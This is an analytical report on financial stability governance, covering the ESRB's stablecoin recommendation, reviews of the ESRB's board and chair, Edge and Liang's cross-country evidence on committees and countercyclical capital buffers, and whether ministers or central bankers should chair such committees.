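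One of these safeguards would let only customers of EU-authorised crypto firms redeem tokens in Europe. In the example, it would turn away the foreign holders of $4.75 billion, at least at first. But the ESRB points out in its recommendation that European crypto firms may pass on redemption requests from customers abroad as part of their normal service. A foreign holder could become a customer of such a firm or sell the tokens to an existing customer. Requiring the European issuer to hold a dedicated liquidity buffer would be more robust, but a buffer big enough for a run by holders worldwide would probably make joint issue unprofitable.

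The Commission extended the deadline for replies to its MiCA review consultation from 31 August to 30 September 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission extends deadline for responding to its MiCA review consultation* (2026). A week before the consultation closed, the EU's central banks asked for new powers to curb tokens tied to foreign currencies and for EU-level supervision of crypto firms, according to Euronews' *ECB calls for tougher EU crypto rules and curbs on dollar stablecoins* (2026). A draft report by the European Parliament's economic affairs committee had also called on the Commission to propose legislation on multi-issuer stablecoins, according to Ledger Insights' *EU ECON committee report calls for multi-issuer stablecoin legislation*.

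It is hard to tell how much of this the ESRB caused. MiCA already required the Commission to report on the regulation by 30 June 2027, including on whether the EU needs a system for recognising foreign rules. The ESRB had argued in its recommendation that waiting that long would be unwise. Taylor Wessing does not expect any new law before 2028, more than two years after the ESRB asked for a decision within about three months. Until then, companies can keep issuing tokens this way.

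The ESRB's list of assessments planned for 2026 does not include the stablecoin recommendation, so the Commission may not be graded on it for some time. The Commission has a vote on the board that will approve the grade. If the board accepts the Commission's reasons for refusing the main request, the ESRB's statistics will count the refusal as inaction sufficiently explained.

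## The ESRB's large board and the reviews of its governance

The ESRB consists largely of the authorities it oversees, so the Commission will have a vote on the assessment of its own response on stablecoins. Supporters think this breadth is the ESRB's main strength, because its members together know every country and every part of finance. Critics think that a board with 37 votes is slow and that its members judge one another too leniently. Reviewers have examined the question five times since 2013, and the board now has more member institutions than it had at the first review.

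### A risk's route to the board

The ECB provides and pays for the ESRB's small permanent staff, the Secretariat. Each quarter, the Secretariat starts by checking whether any risk on the previous quarter's list has changed materially. Two working groups, one specialising in risk analysis and the other in policy instruments, discuss its draft. The draft then goes to the Advisory Technical Committee, where every member institution has a seat. ECB staff also write a quarterly surveillance note and present their own view to both the committee and the board. A small team, with two people from each working group, revises the Secretariat's draft to reflect both groups' views.

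The Steering Committee then prepares the meeting of the General Board, which makes the decisions. The committee had 14 members in 2017 and usually met by telephone, according to the European Commission's *Effect Analysis* (2017). The Advisory Scientific Committee, made up mostly of academics, only occasionally contributes to the quarterly discussion.

The ESRB rates risks yellow, orange or red, and the ratings rarely change. Its 2024 review group found few material changes over 28 quarters from 2018 onwards. One reason is that the financial system changes slowly. Another is that members may worry too much about missing a risk, so risks rated orange or red tend to stay there. The group compared this with the terrorist alert system that the United States used from 2002 to 2011, which changed level almost twice as often and was at red for only one month. A national supervisor has little reason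 to act on a red rating this quarter if the risk was also red all last year.

A recommendation takes much longer to produce than a rating. Suppose a working group notices a new weakness in January. The technical committee discusses it in February, and the board asks experts for a full study in March. If the study takes two quarters, the board can adopt a recommendation in September at the earliest.

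The board must then inform the Council before publishing a recommendation. According to the first review, ESRB (2013), this added about three weeks, because the board gave the Council ten working days to react and then held another written procedure on publication. The Council had no comment on any of the first five recommendations. The reviewers proposed that the board decide on adoption and publication together and publish ten calendar days later. In 2025 the ESRB still took 25 days to publish its stablecoin recommendation after adopting it, though it may have had other reasons to wait.

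### Consensus, with a vote in reserve

The board can decide by majority but generally reaches a consensus. Its recommendations are not binding, so they work only if they persuade the people who receive them, many of whom sit on the board. Governors will find it harder to ignore a recommendation they agreed to than one they voted against.

Consensus also suited a new institution. The 2013 reviewers thought that in its first years the ESRB had inevitably chosen subjects that interested all its members and avoided controversial ones, such as forbearance, where supervisors let weak banks put off dealing with their problems.

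The drawback is that members may settle for whatever nobody objects to. The 2024 group called this herding bias and warned of risk assessments based on "the lowest common denominator".

The 2013 reviewers recommended that the ESRB use majority rule more often and hold fewer formal votes. In a formal vote, every voting member had to fill in a slip, and two-thirds of them had to take part. The ESRB held formal votes even on some routine data requests, just because one member had commented on them. The reviewers wanted simpler written procedures for that kind of business. On difficult subjects, they wanted the board to go ahead without waiting for its last few members to agree.

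### Six years to one change in the law

The 2013 group consisted of the ECB's Vice-President, Vítor Constâncio, and the chairs of the two advisory committees, Stefan Ingves and André Sapir. All three had votes on the board they were reviewing. They found that board members valued the wide membership and that few wanted to exclude anyone. To speed up the board's work, they suggested letting the technical committee approve data requests or giving the Steering Committee more to do. The second idea was unpopular because not every voting member sits on the Steering Committee.

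The group was more worried about the ECB, which was about to become the supervisor of the euro area's banks. The ESRB might one day need to warn the ECB, and the ECB's own President would deliver the warning. The group suggested adding up to ten professionals to the Secretariat, which then had 22 posts, so that it would rely less on the ECB's analysis. It also described two alternatives to having the ECB President as chair: a serving central bank governor with a three-year term, or a full-time chair. It did not decide who should chair the board, because the ESRB's recommendations were not binding and the President's reputation gave them weight.

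The IMF published a technical note on the ESRB's role in the same month, March 2013. The Commission's paper the following year drew on this note, 137 replies to the Commission's consultations and a study for the European Parliament, but referred to all these sources as "stakeholders". Readers therefore can't tell from the paper which criticisms came from the IMF, the only one of the five reviewers without a seat on the board.

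Most respondents wanted faster decisions and suggested a smaller board or more delegation, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2014). Many complained that members thought too much about their own countries, and some that the ESRB concentrated too much on banks. Most central banks, which have the most votes, were happy with the board's composition.

One suggestion was to keep the ECB President as chair and add a full-time managing director, who would run the ESRB day to day and represent it elsewhere. The director would also be easier to hold to account, because the public saw the chair mainly as the head of the ECB.

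The Commission did not propose a new law until September 2017. By then the ECB President's five-year term as chair had been over for almost two years, and the President had simply carried on. The European Commission considered a smaller board and rejected it because the broad, high-level membership was the ESRB's "major strength". It also rejected turning the ESRB into an independent agency, which would have cost it the ECB's expertise. Instead it proposed to:

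- make the ECB President the permanent chair
- let the head of the Secretariat represent the ESRB in outside meetings
- give votes to the ECB's banking supervision arm and the Single Resolution Board
- name the ECB, as a bank supervisor, among the bodies the ESRB can warn

The 2019 amendments confirmed the ECB President as chair. They also added the two banking bodies as non-voting members, so the board grew but the central banks' majority did not change.

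The ECB's weight on the board also matters when the ECB itself is under discussion. Since Bulgaria adopted the euro in January 2026, 21 of the 27 national governors have belonged to the ECB's Governing Council, along with its President and Vice-President. Even if every member voted, a recommendation to the ECB would need the support of at least 11 of those 23 people, and a confidential warning the support of at least five. Such support is possible. The 2013 group noted that the ESRB and the ECB had taken different positions in past votes, though never on matters that directly affected the ECB's interests.

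### The 2024 review

Olli Rehn, the governor of Finland's central bank and the ESRB's first vice-chair, led the next review. The other members were Luis de Guindos, the ECB's Vice-President; Pablo Hernández de Cos, the chair of the technical committee; and Stephen Cecchetti, a vice-chair of the scientific committee. Like their predecessors, all four had votes on the board. They surveyed the members of the technical committee, who work for the same institutions.

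They concluded unanimously that the mandate was right and saw no reason to change the membership or the operating methods. They said that majority rule and the duty to act or explain helped counter inaction bias. This is hard to reconcile with their own remarks about consensus and herding, because majority rule helps only if members expect the board to use it to overrule a reluctant minority.

The insiders were more critical of the ESRB's work than of its structure. They found that the public often couldn't tell ESRB messages from ECB ones, and that few people read the ESRB's publications. Its annual report had 294 views in a year, while the ECB's half-yearly *Financial Stability Review* had 7,077 in about five months. They suggested that the first vice-chair do more of the public speaking. They also suggested assessing risks twice a year instead of four times, so that staff would have time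 for deeper work and the ESRB would focus less on short-term market events.

Their main proposal on leadership was for the board to appoint a Secretary General for a five-year term, renewable once. Currently, the ECB appoints the head of the Secretariat after consulting the board. The change would reduce the ECB's control over the Secretariat while leaving the position of chair unchanged, and it would require new legislation.

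| Review | Size and speed | ECB and leadership | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESRB group, 2013 | Keep all members; more majority rule, more delegation | More staff; consider a separate chair | Data procedures still slow in 2024; no separate chair |
| Commission, 2014 | Respondents wanted quicker decisions, perhaps a smaller board | Managing director suggested alongside the ECB President | No managing director |
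| Commission, 2017 | Keep the board; strengthen the Steering Committee and Secretariat | ECB President as permanent chair | ECB President confirmed in 2019; two new members without votes |
| ESRB group, 2024 | Keep the board; perhaps assess risks twice a year | Secretary General appointed by the board | Needs a change in the law |

### Does size explain the delay?

The critics' best evidence that the ESRB acts slowly comes from the euro area's debt crisis. The ESRB sent two confidential warnings to governments in July and September 2011, but it never asked the Council to declare an emergency, which would have given the EU's supervisory authorities extra powers. According to the 2013 group, members feared that markets would find out and thought the procedure involved too many institutions for a crisis. Size was only part of the problem, because members also weren't sure what the extra powers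 would amount to.

In 2017 the Commission replied that slow decisions hadn't been a major impediment, because the ESRB had mostly issued guidance, for which careful analysis mattered more than speed. This is true but somewhat circular, since a body that cannot move quickly is likely to stick to work that doesn't require speed.

In the ESRB's ordinary work, the delays that matter are too long to be the result of meeting procedures. The board met about twenty times between warning Austria about its housing market and recommending binding limits. A board of ten could have been just as slow if its members had wanted to give the voluntary guidelines time to work, or had been reluctant to press a colleague. The case supports the complaint about national loyalties more than the complaint about size, although patience with the guidelines explains the delay nearly as well.

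Defenders of the large board can cite the housing reviews, in which it was strict with many of its own members' countries. They also have a good argument that a smaller board could miss important information. A weakness in one country's property funds may matter because banks in another have lent to them, and a smaller board would be less likely to include both supervisors. Most of that information passes through the technical committee and working groups, however, so a smaller decision-making board could keep much of the benefit. In 2014 the Commission mentioned one way to do this, by having some members represent several authorities or countries. Three years later it objected that a smaller board would lose the high-level participation that gives the ESRB's advice authority.

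### Ninety extra tasks

The General Board responded to the Rehn group in June 2025, according to the contents list of the ESRB's annual report. Finadium's *ESRB calls for stablecoin scrutiny, flags NBFI risk analysis* reports that the board agreed on the follow-up and particularly emphasized two recommendations, a comprehensive framework for assessing risk and a system-wide approach to policy. Neither recommendation concerns how the board itself works.

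The group had also asked the Secretariat to check which of the ESRB's legal duties were worth keeping. The ESRB found around 90 tasks in EU laws other than its founding regulation, nearly twice as many as the group had listed. It scored each from 1 to 4 for relevance to systemic risk and proposed to end or reduce its role in about 30. The ESRB published this work on 11 December 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Simplification of ESRB tasks through legislative amendments* (2025).

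One easy choice concerned the ESRB's power to give guidance on certain minimum values in banks' mortgage risk models, which it has never used and would lose little by giving up. Another task was to help with a report, due by the end of 2021, on funds that hold euro area government bonds. Nobody had asked for the ESRB's input by late 2025, but the task scored 4 and stays on the list.

The ESRB estimates that dropping or reducing the 30 tasks would free only about two full-time staff, or roughly three working weeks a year per task. Changes to its internal rules, which need no legislation, free almost one more. These consultations therefore explain little of the Secretariat's shortage of analysts, and ending them would not free enough staff for the system-wide stress tests that the Rehn group wanted.

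Another proposal could speed up the board's work more. For some buffers, the board has to adopt a recommendation each time it wants other countries to match a national measure, as it did with Austria's buffer on property loans. The ESRB wants matching to become automatic above a certain size, which would take a recurring item off the agenda of 78 institutions.

The European Commission was supposed to report by the end of 2024 on the ESRB's mission and organisation, including possible alternative models, but it doesn't appear to have done so. The closest substitute is its *Competitiveness of the Banking Sector and the Single Market in Banking* (2026), published in July. The report says that so many authorities apply the banking rules that nobody has an overview of the rules' combined effect, and the Commission promises stronger coordination between the authorities. It does not discuss the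 ESRB's size or its chair. It also says that the Commission will consider having the ESRB and the European Banking Authority report regularly on whether banks' capital requirements are adequate, which would give the ESRB Secretariat a new task while it is trying to drop existing ones. The Commission plans to present its proposals in the first quarter of 2027.

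## Do stronger committees tighten more? Evidence from 58 countries

The ESRB, the FPC and FSOC differ in too many ways for a comparison of the three to show how much any single feature matters. Edge and Liang, who counted the world's financial stability committees, also recorded how each one worked in mid-2018. Their sample of 58 countries consists of 28 advanced economies and 30 emerging or developing ones. They used mainly the authorities' own websites so they could apply the same definitions everywhere. They left out the ESRB because it covers many countries.

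### Sorting the committees

Only three of the 47 committees, those of France, Malaysia and the UK, had hard powers. Ten more could make comply-or-explain recommendations, and the rest had soft powers at most.

Powers are not the only thing that might help a committee act, so Edge and Liang looked at four features: whether legislation created the committee, whether it has a chair, whether it votes (or formally decides by consensus), and whether it has hard or semi-hard powers. Adding these up into a score would have meant deciding how much each is worth. They used cluster analysis instead, which puts similar cases together. Each committee gets a 1 or a 0 for each feature, so the basic distance between two committees is the number of features on which they differ. The method starts with 47 groups of one and keeps merging groups that are alike. Edge and Liang stopped at four groups, the number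 at which the groups were most distinct from one another relative to the variation inside them:

| Committees in group | Created by law | Has a chair | Votes | Hard or semi-hard powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 12 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 0 |
| 13 | 13 | 13 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

So 12 committees looked able to act. Edge and Liang describe the 23 committees in the bottom two rows as lacking two or more basic features, but Hong Kong's committee, the one among them with a semi-hard power, lacked only a vote.

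A weak committee would matter less if the country's central bank could act instead, but 10 of the 23 weak committees were in countries whose central banks did not regulate banks and could set neither the countercyclical buffer nor limits on mortgages relative to property values. Of the 47 countries, 21 had neither a committee nor a central bank that seemed equipped to act.

Many governments may have intended their committee only as a place for agencies to talk. Edge and Liang estimate that a country has a 93% chance of having a committee if its central bank regulates no firms, and a 60% chance if the central bank regulates banks and other firms. That suggests countries set up committees mostly to bring separate agencies together. An IMF survey supports this reading, since half of the 44 countries in both datasets did not list their committee as an authority for macroprudential policy.

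The data describe what committees are allowed to do, which can differ from what they have done. Edge and Liang cite FSOC's recommendation on money market funds as an example of comply-or-explain in practice, but FSOC never finalized the recommendation.

### Testing the committees on one tool

In *Financial Stability Governance and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers*, Edge and Liang (2020) checked whether the committees that looked stronger on paper did more. They chose the countercyclical capital buffer because it is new, has a purely macroprudential purpose and requires authorities to reconsider the rate regularly.

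The study covers 54 countries from 2015 to 2019, which gives 270 observations. Each observation is 1 if the country's buffer was above zero that year and 0 if it wasn't, so the study measures having a buffer rather than tightening. A country that left its buffer at 1% for three years counts three times, and one that raised its buffer from 0.5% to 2.5% counts no more than one that left its buffer at 0.5%.

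Their logit model adds up a score *s* for each country and year and converts it into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−s). The score depends on credit growth in the two previous years, economic growth, inflation, what the 2007–08 banking crisis cost the government, and the committee's features. It also includes a term for anything else that makes a country more or less inclined to use the buffer. By then Edge and Liang had slightly widened their definition of powers to include formal advice on the buffer, and they counted 13 committees in the strongest group and 13 in the weakest.

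These are the estimated chances that a country's buffer was above zero. The right-hand column assumes credit growth about eight percentage points above average in both previous years:

| Arrangement | Average conditions | After rapid credit growth |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest committees | 21% | 50% |
| Committees in between | 15% | 21% |
| Weakest committees | 7% | 18% |
| No committee | 17% | 38% |

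Countries with strong committees are 14 percentage points more likely to tighten than countries with weak ones, and the gap widens to 32 points after a credit boom, when a buffer is most useful. But countries with no committee, where a single agency is responsible, come within four points of the strongest group. The results are therefore much stronger evidence against weak committees than for strong ones.

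The estimate for a strong committee falls from 50% with two member agencies to 12% with five, which is below the figure for countries with no committee. Edge and Liang attribute this to the difficulty of coordination. But the number of agencies on a committee mostly reflects how many regulators the country already had, so the result may be due more to fragmented regulation than to committee size. Edge and Liang tested one version of this objection, that countries with bigger markets outside banking have more regulators and less use for a bank buffer. The effect of committee size remained after they controlled for the development of those markets.

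The largest estimate concerns who makes the decision. If the committee or the finance ministry sets the buffer directly, or the committee formally advises on it, the probability is 45% to 50%. If a central bank or a separate bank regulator sets it, the probability is 13% to 18%. Edge and Liang suggest that a body that has never set capital requirements has to build a new process for regularly judging risk, and that running it makes the body accountable for the result, while a bank regulator can carry on much as before.

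Edge and Liang also read the results as evidence of politicians' motives. Lawmakers may create a committee to hand a technical job to experts, or to show angry voters that they have done something. Edge and Liang think the strong, small committees fit the first motive and most of the others fit the second. Coordination, the motive their earlier paper found, explains the weak committees about as well, without implying that lawmakers acted for show.

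### Fourteen countries

Only 14 countries had used the buffer by May 2019. Sorted by type of committee, they look like this:

| Arrangement | Countries | Used the buffer | Which |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest committees | 13 | 7 | Denmark, France, Germany, Hong Kong, Iceland, Luxembourg, UK |
| Committees in between | 21 | 2 | Bulgaria, Sweden |
| Weakest committees | 13 | 2 | Ireland, Norway |
| No committee | 11 | 3 | Czechia, Lithuania, Slovakia |

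The pattern is visible without any statistics, but it depends on very few countries. Hong Kong is one of the seven users in the top row, although in the 2019 paper its committee did not vote and was in the middle group. If it had stayed there, the strongest group would have had six users among 12 countries and the middle group three among 22. The result on who sets the buffer is even more fragile, because a committee or the government sets it in only six countries, four of which (Denmark, France, Norway and the UK) used it.

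Edge and Liang checked whether their result came only from the two committees that set the buffer themselves, in France and the UK. Without those two in the strongest group, the effect was smaller and fell just short of the usual thresholds for statistical significance, though they call it "barely significant". They also ran the test on 2019 alone, to avoid counting the same country five times. The effect of a strong committee had the same sign but was significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds.

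The data give no sign, though, that strong committees acted sooner. Norway and Sweden raised their buffers first, in 2013 and 2014, and neither had a committee in the strongest group. Among countries that raised a buffer, the typical one with a strong committee first did so in 2018, and the typical one in the other group in 2016. The comparison proves little, because it has only seven countries on each side and credit may have picked up later in France and Germany than in Scandinavia.

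Iceland shows how a strong committee can work without setting requirements itself. Its committee recommended a buffer of 1% in January 2016, 1.25% that September and 1.75% in April 2018. The bank regulator, which had the legal authority to set the buffer, adopted the recommendation each time. The regressions are meant to test whether the regulator would have done the same on its own, but they can do so only if Iceland resembles countries without such a committee in other respects.

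### Cause or choice

After a banking collapse, a government might create a powerful committee and also want banks to hold more capital, without the first causing the second. Edge and Liang therefore control for the severity of each country's crisis, measured by the cost to the government or by the peak share of bad loans, and the committee effect remains.

The study also estimates a model that explains committee strength and use of the buffer together. The committee effect remains, but none of the variables used to predict committee strength, such as income, the rule of law and the cost of the crisis, is significant. The model can therefore do little to correct for the reasons countries choose strong committees.

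The remaining difficulty is that the results may reflect differences between countries that the researchers could not measure. Edge and Liang's model assumes that a country's unmeasured characteristics are unrelated to the factors in the regression. Döme and Sigmund (2025) point out this assumption in *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, when discussing a different paper that uses the same kind of model. If Danish officials were unusually cautious, for example, they might both design a strong committee and raise the buffer early, and the model would attribute the early increase to the committee. The standard remedy is to compare each country only with itself over time, but that fails here because committees seldom change.

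Geography could confound the result. Thirty of the 58 countries were in the European Economic Area (here the EU plus Norway and Iceland), and 13 of those 30 used the buffer. Of the other 28, only Hong Kong did. European countries shared a legal framework for the buffer and, from 2014, the ESRB's guidance on setting it. The ESRB also issued a recommendation in 2011 on the mandates of national macroprudential authorities. European rules could therefore have encouraged both well-designed committees and positive buffers. Edge and Liang's published regressions do not separate European countries from the others. Separating them would be the most useful single check on the result.

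However, countries with the weakest committees were about as rich as those with the strongest, and had about as much bank credit relative to the size of their economies. Wealth and large banking systems therefore don't explain why one group used the buffer more than the other.

Edge and Liang also tested a second tool, the capital surcharge on banks whose failure would damage the whole system. Having a strong committee made no difference to whether a country's minimum surcharge was at least 1%. If countries with strong committees were simply stricter with banks, they would probably be stricter here too, so this result supports the case that the committees themselves affect the countercyclical buffer. It also suggests that their influence doesn't extend to every tool. International standards largely prescribe the surcharge, and the bank regulator writes it into its rules once. Edge and Liang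 conclude that a committee mainly influences decisions that recur and leave room for judgement.

### Successive versions

An August 2019 draft of *Financial stability committees and the countercyclical capital buffer* (Edge and Liang, 2020) reported that countries with the strongest committees were twice as likely to use the buffer as countries with less strong ones. The January 2020 version reports that they were three times as likely, because it compares them only with countries that have the weakest committees. The journal version, *Financial Stability Committees and the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (Edge and Liang, 2022), defines a strong committee more simply, by its tools and voting process, and reaches the same conclusion by looking at increases in the buffer. This agreement across definitions makes the finding more credible, though all the versions draw on largely the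 same few countries.

The versions also agree that credit growth matters and that the official indicator does not. The Basel Committee, which sets international bank standards, advises authorities to start from the credit gap, the difference between a country's ratio of credit to GDP and its long-run trend. Under its guide, the buffer is zero if the gap is below two percentage points, 1.25% at a gap of six, and 2.5% at ten or more. In the 2020 data, the countries that used the buffer had an average gap of minus 7.9 points, so the guide would have set it at zero for most of them. Herz and Keller (2023), in *How Do Regulators Set the Countercyclical Capital Buffer?*, also found that the gap was not crucial to decisions, and called this a puzzle. One explanation is that the credit boom before 2008 pushed the estimated trend so high that later borrowing looked low by comparison. When the guide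 gives a buffer of zero, officials who want one have to rely on judgement, which is probably why the design of the committee could matter.

### Central banks and speed

Edge and Liang knew of only one earlier study of how institutions affect the use of macroprudential tools. Lim and colleagues at the IMF (2013) measured how quickly 39 countries acted to restrain credit between 2008 and 2011, and found faster responses where the central bank had a bigger role. Edge and Liang, by contrast, found that central banks that set the buffer were about as likely to use it as separate regulators.

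The two results can both be right. Lim and colleagues studied many tools, mostly in emerging economies, at a time when few countries had a committee. Edge and Liang studied one tool, mostly used in Europe. Speed also differs from use, and Norway and Sweden show that a country can move early without a strong committee. A central bank can chair a committee that has no powers, and Edge and Liang object that the IMF study considered the central bank's strength but not what the committee could do. They say most earlier work, including a 2016 study by Masciandaro and Volpicella of what drives the choice of macroprudential arrangements, also assumes that a stronger central bank means a more effective system.

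### What one buffer leaves out

A country can tighten without using the countercyclical buffer. The UK counts as inactive in 2015, even though its limit on large mortgages was already binding on lenders. Edge and Liang left out limits on borrowers because governments also use them to protect consumers, and because some people regard them as more intrusive and so in need of even stronger institutions. Leaving them out is a reasonable way to get a clean test, but they are the politically hardest measures, for which a committee would need the most support.

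Edge and Liang also don't say whether raising the buffer was the right decision. Döme and Sigmund come closest to an answer, calculating that if European authorities had followed the Basel guide before 2008, banks would have held about €289 billion of extra capital in 2006. Governments later spent roughly €240 billion supporting financial institutions. The comparison is encouraging but rough, since extra capital in one country's banks does not cover losses in another's. It also assumes that authorities would have followed the guide, although Döme and Sigmund find in the same paper that authorities don't follow it.

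### A buffer for normal times

When Edge and Liang collected their data, most countries expected a buffer of zero in normal times, and the UK was the exception. Many have since adopted a "positive neutral" rate, a normal rate above zero. One reason was the pandemic, which showed that a shock can arrive without a credit boom, and few countries had much to release. The Basel Committee addressed the idea in its *Newsletter on positive cycle-neutral countercyclical capital buffer rates* (2022). According to Finadium's *ECB and ESRB urge “positive neutral” approach to countercyclical capital buffers*, a joint report by the two bodies counted 17 countries in the European Economic Area that had adopted it, more than the 14 users that Edge and Liang found among all 58 countries.

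Spain did so through its central bank. According to Banco de España's *Supervision Report 2024*, the bank approved a new framework and set the buffer at 0.5% in October 2024, to apply a year later. It planned to raise the buffer to 1% from October 2026 if risks stayed at a standard level. The bank's timetable lists Spain's financial stability committee as a body to notify.

Döme and Sigmund studied quarterly decisions in the EU, Norway and Iceland from 2014 to 2023. They found that a country's buffer rate depended mainly on whether it had adopted the positive neutral approach, and also on how it funds bank supervision. The first finding is partly true by definition, because a country that has decided to keep a buffer in normal times will usually have one. But it also fits Edge and Liang's result on the surcharge for important banks. Once a country has settled its normal rate, each quarter's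 decision involves less judgement, so the committee's strength should matter less.

Countries with a normal rate expect to start building buffers sooner, but not to have higher ones at the peak of a boom. Officials still have to decide when to start and whether to go above the normal rate. In Eurofi (2026), a record of discussions among officials and the financial industry, one official says that differences in when countries activate the buffer, and how ambitiously, can come from political pressure or a lack of institutional capacity as well as from differences in risk. Edge and Liang's data stop in 2019, before the first large-scale release of the buffer and before most of these new frameworks existed. Repeating their test now would mean looking for countries that have gone above their own normal rate, and there are probably fewer than 14.

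## Who should chair: the finance ministry or the central bank

The chair of a financial stability committee sets its agenda and speaks for it in public. Edge and Liang found that in mid-2018 finance ministries chaired or co-chaired 25 of the 47 national committees and central banks 18. Both totals include three committees that the two chaired together. Of the other seven, some had a rotating chair and some had no chair, and the researchers could not identify Saudi Arabia's.

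Finance ministry chairs, like the US Treasury Secretary, are therefore more common than central bank chairs, like the Governor of the Bank of England. Britain was also one of only seven countries whose finance ministry was not a full member of the committee. The ESRB was not in the count, but it is even further from the American model than the FPC is, because the ECB President chairs it and no finance ministry has a vote. Among euro area countries, finance ministries chaired seven committees, including those of France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and central banks chaired six.

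### The case for a governor

Supporters of a central bank chair point to inaction bias. A minister will probably face voters before tightening brings any visible benefit, while a governor with a fixed term won't. If the chair can also hold back proposals, committees led by governors should act sooner. The IMF shares this view, and Edge and Liang quote it as saying that central banks can "help shield macroprudential policy from political interference". It also worries that a prominent role for a minister could compromise the independence of the committee's regulators and central bankers.

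The weakest premise in the case for a central bank chair is that governors are free of political pressure. A governor may hesitate to cap mortgage lending for fear that an angry parliament would curtail the central bank's independence over interest rates.

Central banks also claim expertise. The ESRB recommended in 2011 that they take a leading role in each country, citing their experience with prices and exchange rates and their existing work on financial stability. Central bankers dominate the ESRB's board, so they had an interest in this recommendation. The evidence is mixed, and it concerns supervising banks, not chairing committees. Edge and Liang cite a 1995 study by Goodhart and Schoenmaker, which found fewer bank failures where the central bank was also the supervisor, and a 2014 study by Koetter and colleagues, which found no such difference in bad loans across 44 countries.

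Independence over interest rates works as a kind of public contract because anyone can compare inflation with the target. In slides on central bank independence, Wilkins (2026) contrasts this with financial stability, where there are multiple objectives, success often means that something did not happen, and losses can surface years after the mistake. A minister could neglect financial stability for a whole term without anyone noticing, which is a reason to prefer a governor. But a governor could also neglect it unnoticed, because voters would have no measure like inflation to check.

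Some economists think that one institution should not be responsible for both inflation and financial stability. A central bank with both jobs may be tempted to allow unexpected inflation when debts become dangerous, because inflation reduces their real value. If prices rise by 10% more than expected, a household's £225,000 debt falls to about £205,000 in real terms. A central bank that expects to have this option will be less strict about debt in the first place, and the country may end up with more debt and more inflation. Frank Smets argued in 2014 that separate objectives, tools and accountability for the two jobs would limit the problem. Giving financial stability to a separate regulator would achieve this separation as well as giving it to a minister would.

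### The case for a minister

The democratic argument for having a minister as chair is that some stability measures determine who can borrow, and voters should be able to remove the people who make such choices, as they can with a minister.

Governments seem more inclined to keep control of mortgage limits than of bank capital requirements. Edge and Liang found that ministries or other parts of government controlled the countercyclical capital buffer in four of the 53 countries that had one, but controlled limits on loans relative to property values in nine of 39. Belgium's central bank has said that lending limits should be the federal government's responsibility because they affect some groups more than others.

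Goodhart's objection to concentrated power applies to any policy tool. Governments appear to share his objection, since Edge and Liang found that central banks with wide supervisory powers and more political independence were unlikely to also control loan-to-value limits.

Ministries also have an authority that other members lack. Regulators may resent instructions from a fellow regulator, whereas a ministry can bring them together and take a bill to parliament if they lack a power. It may also control taxes, such as the stamp duties that have been among Singapore's most important measures against rising house prices. A ministry may also want its own insight into the financial sector. Denmark's new government dropped the idea of moving bank supervision into the central bank for this reason after the 2011 election, according to an article that the BIS published.

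### Goals for ministers, tools for central banks

In *Central Bank Independence Revisited* (2018), Ed Balls, a former British minister, and his co-authors Howat and Stansbury proposed dividing the work between politicians and central banks. They distinguished operational independence, the freedom to choose how to reach a goal, from political independence, which means that politicians can't influence the goals or appointments. They found that operational independence went with lower inflation, but that in advanced economies political independence made no visible difference. They concluded that politicians could have more say over goals without doing harm.

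In their model, a government-chaired body of regulators and central bankers would watch for systemic risks and rank them, and the central bank would use its tools without asking the government. If the body decided household debt was the main danger, for example, the central bank alone would choose whether to cap mortgages and at what level. They thought the US had too few tools for this, and that Britain had put so much inside the Bank of England that it risked groupthink and an eventual political backlash against the Bank's independence.

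The difficulty, as Wilkins describes it, is that a government can set an inflation goal of 2% and leave the rest to the central bank, but nobody has an equivalent number for financial stability. A minister could therefore rank household debt fourth on the list of priorities, which would have much the same effect as a veto. Britain already has a mild version of the model. Parliament approves the FPC's tools, and the Chancellor writes to the committee every year about the government's priorities.

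Duncan and Nolan (2023), in *Reform of the UK Financial Policy Committee*, would have neither the finance ministry nor the central bank chair the FPC. They want it to be independent of the government and outside the Bank, with members from many more fields, because the Bank can currently "mark its own homework" on some of its policies. Their committee would comment publicly on any risk and control few tools, if any. Denmark's committee is a fair guide to how much an advisory committee without tools can achieve, although the central bank's governor chairs it.

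### Denmark and Belgium: the government decides

Denmark's Systemic Risk Council makes recommendations to the government, which has three months to follow them or explain why it has not. The ministries and the financial regulator sit on the council but cannot vote on these recommendations.

Danish ministers have mostly accepted the council's recommendations about bank capital. The council recommended a countercyclical buffer of 0.5% in December 2017 and 1% about six months later, and the business minister decided on 2.5% from March 2023, according to Gronholt-Pedersen's *Danish risk council says still appropriate to increase banks' emergency buffer*. In October 2025 the council recommended renewing a 7% buffer on lending to property companies, with a wider exemption for the safest part of each loan. The minister asked for more time, an election followed in March, and Denmark had no government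 until June. The new minister agreed on 29 June 2026, according to the ESRB's *Notification template for Articles 133 and 134(5) of the Capital Requirements Directives* (2026). The decision took almost nine months, but the delay did little harm because the old buffer was already in place and the change made it slightly looser.

Many Danes have interest-only mortgages, which allow them to repay none of the principal for years. At an interest rate of 1%, a loan of 2.4 million kroner costs 2,000 kroner a month on those terms, and about 7,700 if the borrower repays it over 30 years. In June 2021 the council recommended allowing new interest-only loans only to people borrowing less than 60% of their home's value. The government refused, saying that house prices were rising more slowly, that household debt was well below its pre-crisis level relative to GDP, and that it had already tightened mortgage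 rules since the crisis.

The Systemic Risk Council (2021) replied that it wanted households to be able to withstand a shock, not to control house prices, and that slower price growth did not remove the incentive to borrow heavily. That is a good answer to the government's main point, but the council could only publish it. The council had already asked for legislation on such loans in 2014 (*Restriction of deferred amortisation on mortgage loans*). Denmark's central bank still supported the limit in 2024 (Danmarks Nationalbank, *Economic implications of interest-only mortgages*).

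Belgium has no committee. Its central bank is the macroprudential authority, but some of its rules need the federal government's approval. From 2013, the central bank made banks that use their own risk models add five percentage points to the risk weights on their mortgages. In early 2017 it proposed a stricter version that would also depend on how risky the loans were. The government declined to adopt it and asked the central bank to keep the old rule and look at the risks again.

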